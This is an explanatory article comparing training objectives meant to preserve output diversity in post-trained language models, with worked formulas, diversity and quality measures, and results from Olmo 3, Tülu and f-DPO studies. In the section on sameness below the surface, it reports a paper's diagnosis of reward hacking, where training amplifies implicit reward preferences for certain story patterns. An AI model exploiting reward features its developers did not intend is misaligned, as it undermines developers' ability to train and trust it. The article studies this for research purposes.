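# Do diversity-preserving training objectives work? Comparative evidence on diversity gained and quality lost

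## What do these training methods try to preserve?

A large language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and drawing one at a time, so the same prompt can produce different answers. How much they differ depends a good deal on training. Developers first train a base model to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, followed by training on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Post-training makes answers more useful and more often correct, but it also tends to make repeated answers to the same prompt more alike. Researchers have proposed several modified training objectives that they claim prevent or undo this with little loss of quality.

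In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter assistant model, 10,000 times to describe a random person by first name, city of birth and occupation. More than 10% of the people were named Astrid. OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse, with only about 255 different first names in 10,000 valid descriptions.

The modified objectives try to preserve per-prompt diversity, meaning how much repeated answers to one prompt differ from each other. They focus on differences among good answers, since wrong answers aren't worth preserving. Ordinary quality scores miss a loss of this diversity because they judge one answer per prompt, and each Astrid is a good answer on her own. The loss matters when someone needs many answers, such as a set of invented people for a training dataset or several independent attempts at a hard problem.

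### The objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to train on preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate a response. They then train the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

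maximize over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is a prompt and y is a response. π(y|x) is the probability of y given x under the model being trained, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT. r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E is the average over prompts and over responses sampled from the model being trained. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence.

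So standard RLHF already contains a device for preserving diversity, at least by intention. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty: it keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. How well it can do the second job follows from the best possible π, which has a closed form:

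π∗(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

(The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs dividing by its sum over all responses, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to 1.)

If the reference model produces two responses equally often and the reward model scores one of them 0.5 higher, the trained model should produce the higher-scoring one about 1.6 times as often when β = 1. The ratio rises to about 148 to 1 when β = 0.1, and to about 22,000 to 1 when β = 0.05. How much a gap of 0.5 means depends on the reward model's scale, so values of β from different experiments can't be compared directly. But on any scale the ratio grows exponentially with the gap in reward, so when β is small, a difference that people would barely notice can nearly eliminate a response.

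Without the penalty, when several responses earn the same reward, putting all the probability on one of them is an optimal solution, as Lanchantin and colleagues note. The penalty makes these responses keep the proportions they had in the reference model. This is better, but it also preserves any skew in the reference model. If Astrid starts out fifty times as likely as Miriam and both names earn the same reward, Astrid ends up still fifty times as likely.

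Small reward gaps can arise without anyone intending them. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) describe how a slight majority among annotators can turn into a strong preference for the majority's view once developers pool everyone's judgments into one reward. In their experiments, they trained models towards one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism against collectivism. Weaker regularization made the trained side more dominant by default. It also made the models worse at adopting the other side when prompted to, under both RLHF and DPO. The training signal was deliberately one-sided, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to commercial assistants, which are trained on many objectives at once. The results still suggest that a better prompt may not always restore the range of views a model loses in training.

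Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula above for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log( π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). They then assume, with the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, that the chance of people preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The term with Z(x), which nobody can compute cheaply, is the same for both responses and cancels. That leaves a loss to minimize directly on pairs:

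L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

Here y_w is the response people preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, E is now the average over the dataset of pairs, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, with each probability measured against the reference model's. The target is the same as in RLHF, so the arithmetic for small gaps is also the same.

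### Where the diversity goes

The early controlled evidence on RLHF comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model won more quality comparisons, as judged by GPT-4. Its summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning, though a third measure, which checks whether summaries contradict or entail one another, showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on general instruction following also showed no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

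Kirk and colleagues found that raising β lowered both per-prompt diversity and quality. The formula implies that diversity should rise, because a larger β pulls the trained model back towards the more varied SFT model. Training evidently does not always reach the theoretical optimum, so arguments from the formula alone are somewhat doubtful until tested.

Their comparison also begins at the SFT model, so it leaves out whatever SFT had already removed. A 2024 workshop paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured the steps of the pipeline separately. It distinguished diversity in the next-token predictions from diversity in the finished outputs, and reported that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the two. The fullest accounting so far is by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*.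 They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage, and followed three lineages from the same 7-billion-parameter base model:

- Think, a reasoning model. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two teacher models, and DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- Instruct, a direct-answer model with the same sequence of stages but broader SFT data from several sources.
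- RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

For each of 15 tasks, the study sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between the answers. The table shows how much diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
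|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

In the Think lineage, then, nearly all the diversity loss happens before preference training starts. DPO removes much more diversity in Instruct, where SFT had left some to remove. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the data, because two related teachers cover only a small range of the possible answers, and a model that imitates them well ends up with a similarly small range.

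Instruct's SFT stage starts from the Think model after SFT, so the −38 is a fall of 62 points followed by a rise of 24. The comparison therefore doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of data breadth. It does show that a collapsed model can regain a fair amount of diversity when further training supplies varied examples.

The large average losses from DPO in the Instruct lineage come mostly from summarization and code reasoning. On one set of news articles, semantic diversity drops from 0.282 to 0.083 at the DPO stage. On creative writing prompts, diversity falls from 0.540 in the base model to 0.276 after SFT, 0.225 after DPO, and 0.202 after reinforcement learning. SFT therefore accounts for most of the loss in stories, even in the lineage where DPO does the most harm on average. The same pattern appears on PRISM, a set of prompts on contested values.

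RL-Zero appears to preserve the most diversity in the table, but the quality of its output is lower. Its variants answer 50 to 61% of grade-school mathematics questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Judges rate its stories no better than the base model's, while they prefer Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. Some of the diversity that the other lineages lost also came from incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues count only correct answers, less than 10% of Think's loss of diversity remains on one coding benchmark, but 83% remains on a test of following precise instructions.

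They also argue that the collapse is in the model's weights and has little to do with reasoning before answering, because suppressing the reasoning did not restore diversity. Their per-task figures fit this claim poorly for summarization, though they support it for most other tasks. Without reasoning, the final Think model's diversity on Reddit posts doubles from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Summary quality also fell sharply, so part of the added diversity may just come from bad summaries.

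Other work on reasoning models also suggests that the SFT stage matters. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares a moderately fine-tuned checkpoint with one trained until its loss was almost zero. Before reinforcement learning began, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability across possible continuations, had fallen from 0.184 to 0.024. Accuracy on a single attempt barely changed (15.2% to 15.8%), but the gain from making several attempts shrank from 15.3 to 11.2 points. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) found that a small model trained on SFT examples from twelve teachers solved more problems after reinforcement learning than one trained on the same number of examples from a single teacher. Both papers tested problems with checkable answers, not stories or opinions.

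### Preventing a loss and recovering diversity

Most of the objectives compared here act at the preference stage or later, which limits how much diversity they can be expected to preserve. If a modified objective had preserved all the diversity that Instruct had after SFT, the model would have finished at 0.276 on creative writing instead of 0.202. That is more than a third higher, but still about half of the base model's diversity.

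Such an objective could in principle also restore what SFT removed, because a reward that favours rare answers can lift them above their share in the reference model. But the optimum multiplies π_ref, so an answer that SFT has made extremely unlikely needs an enormous reward advantage to become likely again. In practice, training also has to sample an answer, or find it in its data, before it can reinforce it.

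The proposals fall into three families:

- Some change the penalty term, for example by replacing the KL divergence with a different measure of distance from the reference model.
- Others leave the DPO loss alone and choose its pairs by diversity, as Lanchantin and colleagues do when they set a rare but good response against a common but poor one.
- The third family puts diversity into the reward during reinforcement learning, as in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025).

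A claim that one of these methods "increases diversity" needs to name the comparison model. The usual comparison is with a model that received ordinary DPO or RLHF from the same starting point. A method that produces more diverse outputs than that model has prevented some of the loss that ordinary training would have caused. To have recovered diversity, it must also produce more diverse outputs than the model it started from, which in most of these experiments is an instruct checkpoint, a released model that has already been through its developer's post-training. The base model is a third, much harder comparison, and few papers report it. Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already overused the name Astrid before they trained it, so a method that only prevented further loss would leave that repetition in place.

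The choice of baseline can change a headline number a great deal. On general instructions, Lanchantin and colleagues report that their method yields 46% more unique words than DPO. But DPO had cut the count from the instruct checkpoint's 1,393 to 995, and their method's 1,455 is about 4% above the checkpoint. Quality also improved over the checkpoint. The win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed opponent's, rose from 24% to 42% after a correction for length, about the same as with DPO. Keeping the checkpoint's variety while gaining that much quality is a good result, but it is better described as preventing a loss of variety than as recovering it. When diversity is measured by the entropy of the outputs, the same model scores more than twice as high as the DPO model but 10% below the checkpoint, so whether it recovered any variety depends on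 the measure.

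## How are diversity and quality scored, and what can each score hide?

Researchers use at least half a dozen measures of diversity, and a training method can raise one while lowering another because they count different things. Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, found that unique words and entropy gave opposite results for the same model. The choice of quality score matters just as much, because a method that appears to preserve quality may do so only on the score its developers chose.

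### Differences in wording

The simplest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and researchers pool all the answers to a prompt and count how many different n-grams they contain. Longer answers contain more of them, so some studies correct for length. Karouzos and colleagues use a corrected count called EAD (expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams):

EAD = U / ( V · [ 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T ] )

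U is the number of different n-grams in the pooled answers, T is the total number of n-grams, and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. The denominator is the average number of different items in T random draws from V equally likely items. The study averages the result over n from 1 to 5.

The compression ratio measures the same thing more crudely. Researchers join the answers into one file, compress it with a program such as gzip, and divide the original size by the compressed size. Repeated phrases compress well, so a high ratio means low diversity.

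Both measures count a paraphrase as a new answer, and neither separates repetition between answers from repetition within one. On creative-writing prompts, EAD rises from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while semantic diversity on the same stories falls from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models use varied wording to express much the same content. Base models are prone to repeating themselves within a story, which may explain part of the base model's low EAD but wouldn't explain the fall in semantic diversity.

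### Differences in meaning

To compare meanings, researchers usually use a separate neural network to convert each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. Embedding distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions agree), averaged over all pairs of answers. It is 0 when all the embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated. This is the "semantic diversity" measure used to report the stage-by-stage losses in Olmo 3.

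The Vendi score uses the same similarities but turns them into an effective number of different answers. With K answers, researchers put the similarities into a K-by-K table, divide it by K, and compute the table's eigenvalues λ, which describe how far the answers spread over independent directions. The score is

Vendi = exp( −Σ λ log λ )

This diversity score gives the effective number of different answers in a set of K. It is 1 if all the answers are identical and K if no two have anything in common. Across the 15 tasks, the Olmo 3 base model averages about 3.4 effective answers out of 16, and the fully post-trained models average about 1.8. Karouzos and colleagues point out that agreement between this score and embedding distance isn't independent confirmation, since both use the same embeddings.

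Embeddings are weaker at detecting differences in viewpoint. Two essays on opposite sides of a question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings may be close. One alternative is a classifier trained on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, the probability of contradiction is subtracted from the probability of entailment. The NLI score is 1 minus the average of these differences. A score above 1 means that the answers contradict each other more than they agree.

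Embedding distance and NLI scores give different results on PRISM, the set of prompts on contested values. Embedding distance falls from 0.408 in the base model to 0.091 in Think and 0.090 in Instruct, so the two final models look equally collapsed by that measure. Think's NLI score, however, is 1.04, close to the base model's 1.09, while Instruct's is 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect a real range of positions or incoherence. They also warn that a model could keep a wide statistical spread while losing particular viewpoints, which none of these averages would reveal.

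Researchers can also ask a language model to judge how much two answers differ in content, theme or viewpoint. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1 mini to rate how much two stories overlap in concept and theme. A language model can follow a definition of difference that an embedding can't, but the result depends on the prompt and the model's tendencies as a judge.

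### Sorting answers into classes

NoveltyBench, a benchmark of prompts with many reasonable answers, puts two answers in the same class if a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other. A trained classifier makes that decision. The benchmark's distinct count, distinct_k, is the number of classes among k answers.

The distinct count ignores how evenly the answers fall into the classes. A model whose ten answers split 7, 2 and 1 across three classes gets the same count, 3, as a model whose ten answers split 4, 3 and 3.

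| Measure | Classes of 7, 2 and 1 | Classes of 4, 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct count | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that two of the ten answers differ | 51% | 73% |
| Effective number of classes | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Ten answers make 45 pairs. In the lopsided set, 21 pairs match within the class of seven and one within the class of two, so 23 differ. The more even set has 12 matching pairs and 33 that differ.

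The last row gives the effective number of classes, which is the exponential of the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each class. The two entropies are 0.80 and 1.09. If an embedding model gave a similarity of 1 within classes and 0 between them, embedding distance would reproduce the middle row of the table and the Vendi score would reproduce the last, but real embeddings separate classes much less cleanly.

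Some studies compute entropy from the model's token probabilities instead of from classes of finished answers. This entropy can rise when the model splits probability more evenly between "big" and "large", even though both words express the same idea.

The best measure depends on the use. Someone who will read all ten suggestions may care most about the distinct count, because a single unusual answer is enough to be useful. Someone generating a population of invented people cares about evenness. For that purpose, nine Astrids and one Miriam are much worse than five of each, though both sets have a distinct count of 2.

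Distinct counts from experiments with different k aren't comparable, because the counts tend to rise as k grows. For example, a class with a true probability of 10% will be missing from about 35% of sets of ten answers, and from fewer sets if they are larger. Dividing the count by k overcorrects. Shypula and colleagues show that if a model can produce only a fixed number of different meanings, this ratio falls towards zero as sampling continues. The chance that two answers differ settles at a constant instead, which would be 46% and 66% for models whose true proportions match the two examples.

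### What the quality scores reward

Quality scores fall into two broad groups: predictions of what people would prefer, and checks that a program can carry out.

A reward-model score is the average rating that a reward model gives to a set of answers. It takes little compute, but it can mislead when the same reward model also supplied the training signal. If the reward model slightly overrates a certain style, training can make that style far more common, because a small β exponentially amplifies small differences in reward. The score will then rise because of the reward model's error, even if the answers are no better.

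Scoring quality with the reward model used in training may favour ordinary RLHF over methods that also pursue diversity. Those methods give up some reward, but part of that reward may come from the reward model's errors, so the measured loss of quality could be larger than the real one. Similarly, a model trained to increase embedding distance has an advantage when researchers use embedding distance to measure diversity. A separate grader helps, though two reward models trained on similar preference data may share their errors.

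Most studies now also report a win rate, usually with a language model as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 changed its verdict in about a third of cases when the order of the two answers was swapped, and that weaker judges were less consistent. The weaker judges also tended to prefer answers padded with repetition. The exact rates may not apply to newer judges, but the usual precaution is still to judge each pair in both orders.

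Answer length can badly distort win rates. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) found that one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from under 25% to over 60% depending on whether the prompt asked for concise or wordy answers. The paper's length-controlled win rate uses a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice partly from the difference in length, then estimates what the choice would be if the lengths were equal. This reduced the range to about ten points. The correction matters especially for research on diversity because longer answers also contain more unique words, so a method that only makes answers longer can appear to improve both diversity and quality.

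A win rate also depends on the opponent. In the Olmo 3 study, the final Think and Instruct models both beat the base model in nearly all story comparisons, so a difference in quality between the two is hard to detect from their win rates. Karouzos and colleagues themselves treat their judge results on creative and value-laden tasks as supplementary evidence.

A program can score answers without a judge, but it can check fewer aspects of quality. The benchmark IFEval measures instruction-following accuracy, the share of prompts on which an answer obeys explicit requirements such as a word limit or format. An answer can meet every requirement and still be dull or wrong. Exact-correctness scoring compares the final answer with a known solution or runs generated code on test cases. It is the most reliable of these measures, but it isn't available for stories or opinions, where a loss of diversity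 matters most.

### Diversity among valid answers

Most diversity measures ignore quality. Random strings of tokens would score very well on many of them, and a model that fails in ten different ways looks more varied than one that gives ten similar good answers. If post-training removes the failures, measured diversity can fall even though the user has lost nothing.

Shypula and colleagues address this with a measure they call effective semantic diversity, which counts only differences among outputs that meet a quality standard. Their main experiment uses computer programs, because running them can show whether each one works and whether two do the same thing. They took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the question from each, leaving a description of the input, an example and the outline of a function. One task supplies groups of four real numbers and lets the model decide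 what to do with them.

Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs had the same behaviour if they returned the same outputs on all the test inputs. The basic score is the number of different behaviours among the valid programs, divided by 32. In the worked example above, if the only answer in the smallest class were a program that crashed, the distinct count would still be 3, but this score would be 2 out of 10.

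The researchers used Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models in two sizes, along with Tülu, a family of openly released models post-trained from them. Tülu is useful because its developers released versions after SFT, after DPO and, for Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning. The study compared matched models under three prompt formats. The table compares each kind of preference tuning with SFT on the programming tasks, using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, values above 0.8 or below -0.8 are large.

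| Measure | DPO against SFT | RL against SFT | Both against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | +0.51 | +3.19 | +0.97 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.39 | +2.49 | +0.77 |
| Diversity of code structure | −0.90 | −2.43 | −1.30 |
| Diversity of n-grams | −0.63 | −1.20 | −0.83 |
| Embedding distance | −1.52 | −2.29 | −1.86 |

Preference-tuned models therefore produce more distinct working programs than fine-tuned ones, even though they are less diverse on every measure that ignores validity. This reversal depends mostly on reinforcement learning. For DPO alone, the increase in effective diversity isn't statistically significant (p = 0.27). It also isn't significant under a stricter rule that only accepts programs returning a list of fewer than 1,000 integers (p = 0.064).

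The reversal occurs because preference tuning produces more valid programs. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at the valid programs, the preference-tuned models had more duplicates than the SFT models, with a Cohen's d of −1.31 for semantic diversity. Tuning therefore narrowed the range of valid programs, but it produced enough additional ones to compensate. The preference-tuned model is the better choice for someone limited to 32 attempts, but someone who can easily discard failures and keep sampling might prefer the SFT model, because its valid programs differ more from one another.

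The paper reports a similar reversal for creative writing, where the evidence is weaker. Here a language model rates each story's quality and each pair's similarity. The distance between two stories is the product of their quality scores and 1 minus their similarity. The paper reports a large advantage in effective diversity for DPO over SFT (d = 0.96, p = 0.001), but the raw scores in its appendix for the natural-language experiments don't show this. Effective diversity rises in only 6 of the 12 matched comparisons, and the average is 16.9 for both groups.

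A combined score can hide large changes in both quality and diversity, as one of those comparisons shows. With a plain prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 has a quality rating of 59 out of 100 after SFT and 89 after DPO, while its raw diversity, as rated by the judge, falls from 60 to 31. Effective diversity, the combined score, falls only from 19.8 to 18.1, which makes two models that are very different to use look almost interchangeable. Because the score multiplies the two quality ratings, a rise in quality counts heavily, and effective diversity can increase even as the stories become more alike.

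Some of the quality ratings are also hard to believe. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, built on the same base model as this Tülu, gets 37 with the plain prompt and 24 when the prompt includes two examples, while the base model gets 32 and 29. It seems unlikely that Meta's assistant writes no better than the base model while Tülu writes more than twice as well. The format or length of the answers may have affected the judge, or the prompts may have suited some models poorly.

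### Errors removed and correct answers narrowed

In their Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues ask how much of the diversity lost in post-training came from wrong answers. For each task, they compute embedding distance over all 16 answers to a prompt and again over only the correct ones, leaving out prompts with fewer than two correct answers. If both distances fall, correct answers have become more alike, but if only the distance over all answers falls, the model has mostly stopped making varied mistakes.

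The table gives both distances for the base model and the final Think model. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, MATH harder ones, and MBPP short programming tasks. The next-to-last column is the share of the loss that the study attributes to narrowing among correct answers. The last column is the same share recalculated from the models' averages, by dividing the fall from the base model to Think for correct answers by the fall for all answers.

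| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Think, all | Think, correct | Narrowing, as reported | Narrowing, from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 57–64% | 70% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 57–64% | 71% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.122 | 0.091 | 57–64% | 71% |
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 83% | 95% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 | 38% | 65% |

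The two versions agree that narrowing is greatest on IFEval, but they differ a lot on MBPP. The averages for correct answers leave out some prompts, so subtracting them doesn't split the loss exactly. The reported shares may come from a finer calculation, but all the shares are rough estimates. Still, quality control probably doesn't explain all of the diversity loss, since a large part of it remains on most of these tasks when only correct answers are counted.

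On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained. This result appears to give the strongest support for the quality-control explanation, but it is also the least secure. One set of figures in the study puts the base model's single-attempt accuracy at 1.6%, and another puts it at 18%. In the set with the lower figure, the base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems even once in 16 attempts. If that set is right, its correct answers came from a handful of easy problems, where there may be few sensible ways to write the program. Post-training would then have had almost no variety among correct answers to reduce.

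The study also measures how much correct programs differ in structure, by the share of code fragments that two programs don't have in common. On HumanEval, correct programs became only slightly more alike, with the share falling from 0.59 in the base model to 0.53 in Think. On MBPP, the share fell further, from 0.93 to 0.59, so the HumanEval result shouldn't be generalized to all programming.

How much the narrowing matters depends on the task. Correct answers to a mathematics problem all reach the same result, so they can vary only in method and explanation, and many users won't miss that variety. Users often want variety on open-ended requests, but there is no answer key to separate good responses from bad ones, so researchers have to rely on judges, which introduce problems of their own.

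### Sameness below the surface

Stories can also resemble each other in ways that neither their words nor their embeddings make obvious. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines two such patterns, the emotional arc (how the feeling of a story changes from beginning to end) and the type of opening. It reports that variety in both collapses even when training uses techniques meant to preserve diversity.

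The paper's preliminary diagnosis is reward hacking, in which a model exploits features that raise its reward but aren't what the developers wanted. Here, training amplifies implicit preferences for certain patterns. This fits the earlier arithmetic on small reward gaps. If annotators slightly prefer stories that end in hope, training could make nearly all stories end that way. The characters, settings and vocabulary could still vary widely, and a diversity reward based on words or embeddings would do little to correct the endings.

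The result is a reason for caution about how researchers test these methods, but it doesn't rank the methods. To detect this kind of sameness, researchers would have to sort stories by arc and opening, then measure how evenly the stories are spread across those classes. The measures in the worked example would work for this, but only after someone had chosen these features to sort by.

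## Does changing the penalty term in the objective recover diversity?

The KL penalty in standard RLHF and DPO, known as reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers rather than the reference model's. It heavily penalizes answers that the reference model would rarely give, but barely penalizes dropping answers that the reference model often gave. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's answers, so the penalty grows without limit as the trained model's probability of any of those answers approaches zero. Reverse KL therefore has a reputation for being "mode-seeking" (settling on one peak of a distribution), and forward KL for being "mass-covering" (spreading over all of it). Replacing reverse KL with forward KL is an obvious way to try to keep diversity.

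### Replacing the divergence

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, worked out how to make this swap in DPO. Their method, f-DPO, covers a family of divergences of the form

D_f(π, π_ref) = E_ref[ f(π/π_ref) ]

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 and E_ref is the average over the reference model's answers. The loss becomes

L = −E[ log σ( β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) ) ]

Here f′ is the derivative of f. The ratio u_w = π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) is the factor by which training has changed the probability of the preferred response, and u_l is the same ratio for the rejected response. For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1. The constant 1 cancels, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. For forward KL, f′(u) = −1/u. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically, f′(u) = log(2u/(1 + u)). The α-divergences range from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

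With forward KL, the preferred response's term starts at −β and cannot rise above zero, however likely the response becomes. The loss therefore soon does little to make that response more likely.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's HH dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They then sampled 25 responses to each test prompt at temperature 1. Accuracy in the table below appears to be the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model favours the response that people preferred, so guessing would score 50%. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the responses share, so a lower score means more diversity. Distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and distinct-2 is the same ratio for two-word sequences.

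| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.021 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.021 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.026 | 0.199 |
| α-divergence, 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.028 | 0.206 |
| α-divergence, 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.027 | 0.202 |
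| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.029 | 0.210 |

Forward KL raises distinct-2 by 39% over ordinary DPO, which uses reverse KL, but accuracy falls by about 13 points. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/256, so the test probably used 256 pairs. If so, ordinary DPO and Jensen–Shannon differ by one pair, and the order of the three α-divergences could easily be chance. Forward KL gets 33 fewer pairs right than ordinary DPO, too many to attribute to chance, and its 54% accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing.

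This is a trade-off, but the forward-KL model may be more varied simply because it learned less from the preferences. A DPO model stopped early or trained with a larger β might also have kept more of the starting model's variety. The table can't rule this out because it doesn't compare the divergences at equal accuracy.

Changing the penalty also increases diversity much less than raising the sampling temperature does. Ordinary DPO's distinct-2 rises from 0.062 at temperature 0.6 to 0.657 at 1.4, while switching to forward KL at a fixed temperature adds between 0.03 and 0.06. Some of the variety at 1.4 may be garbled text, which also raises distinct-2.

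When GPT-4 compared answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, it rated Jensen–Shannon above reverse KL, followed by the α-divergences and then, slightly behind, forward KL. But Jensen–Shannon barely changes diversity, and at temperature 1.4 its distinct-2 is lower than ordinary DPO's (0.644 against 0.657). The models were also weak by later standards. In one published example, the Jensen–Shannon model beats a model trained by reinforcement learning even though its own answer contains the same sentence about ribosomes three times.

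### Is the direction of the KL term to blame?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the intuition about mode-seeking and mass-covering doesn't transfer well to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They treat the optimum of the RLHF objective as a target distribution, G, and a little algebra rewrites the whole objective in terms of it:

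E[ r ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖G)

Training can't change log Z, so maximizing the left side means bringing the model as close to G as possible. A model that can match G exactly will do so whether the distance is a forward or a reverse KL. Mode-seeking matters only when the model can't match G and has to leave part of it out. Otherwise, the model's diversity depends on how varied G is.

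GX-Chen and colleagues argue that successful training itself produces collapse, because G usually isn't varied. They give two reasons, both of which follow from the formula for the optimum. First, a small β, such as 0.001, turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Second, when Astrid and Miriam are equally rewarded, Astrid remains more probable whatever the value of β.

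Using forward KL as the penalty gives a different target, which GX-Chen and colleagues warn may not be mass-covering either. The f-DPO formula for the reward makes it possible to check this directly. Solving it for π gives

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( c − r(y) )

where c is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take again two equally common answers with a reward gap of 0.5, and suppose that no others are possible. The two penalties then produce these odds in favour of the better answer:

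| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 148 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10^217 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

At a fixed β, the direction of the KL penalty matters a great deal. But forward KL still concentrates nearly all the probability on one answer when β is small enough. It also leaves equally rewarded answers in their original proportions, so it doesn't help Miriam.

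The f-DPO results fit this picture fairly well. Forward KL produced the most diversity and the lowest accuracy, as expected from a target that follows the preferences less strongly. The results don't show that forward KL gives more diversity for the same quality, because the same β pushes much less strongly towards high reward under forward KL than under reverse KL. Testing that would require tuning β separately for each divergence. The experiment doesn't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues' argument, but it is a weak test of it because it falls outside the conditions in which they expect the worst collapse (a very small β and many correct answers with identical rewards).

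Their argument also describes the target of training, which training doesn't always reach. Kirk and colleagues found that a larger β made summaries less diverse, which neither target predicts.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the reward and keeps the penalty. At β = 0.1, Miriam would need an extra reward of 0.1 × log 50, or about 0.39, to become as likely as Astrid. Their method, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), gives such a bonus to good answers that the reference model rarely produces, and sets its size by comparing them with a good answer that the reference model produces often. They report that MARA increases diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules, with either direction of KL.

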